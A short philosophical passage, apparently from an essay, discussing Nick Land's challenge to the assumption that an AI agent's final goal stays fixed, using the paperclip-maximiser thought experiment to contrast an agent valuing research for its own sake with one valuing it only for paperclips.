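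Land disputes the premise that the goal stays fixed, not the calculation of research's returns. An agent that came to value intelligence for its own sake might well keep studying long after its factories were nearly perfect. But an agent that still wanted only paperclips would continue to value each piece of research by the paperclips it added.
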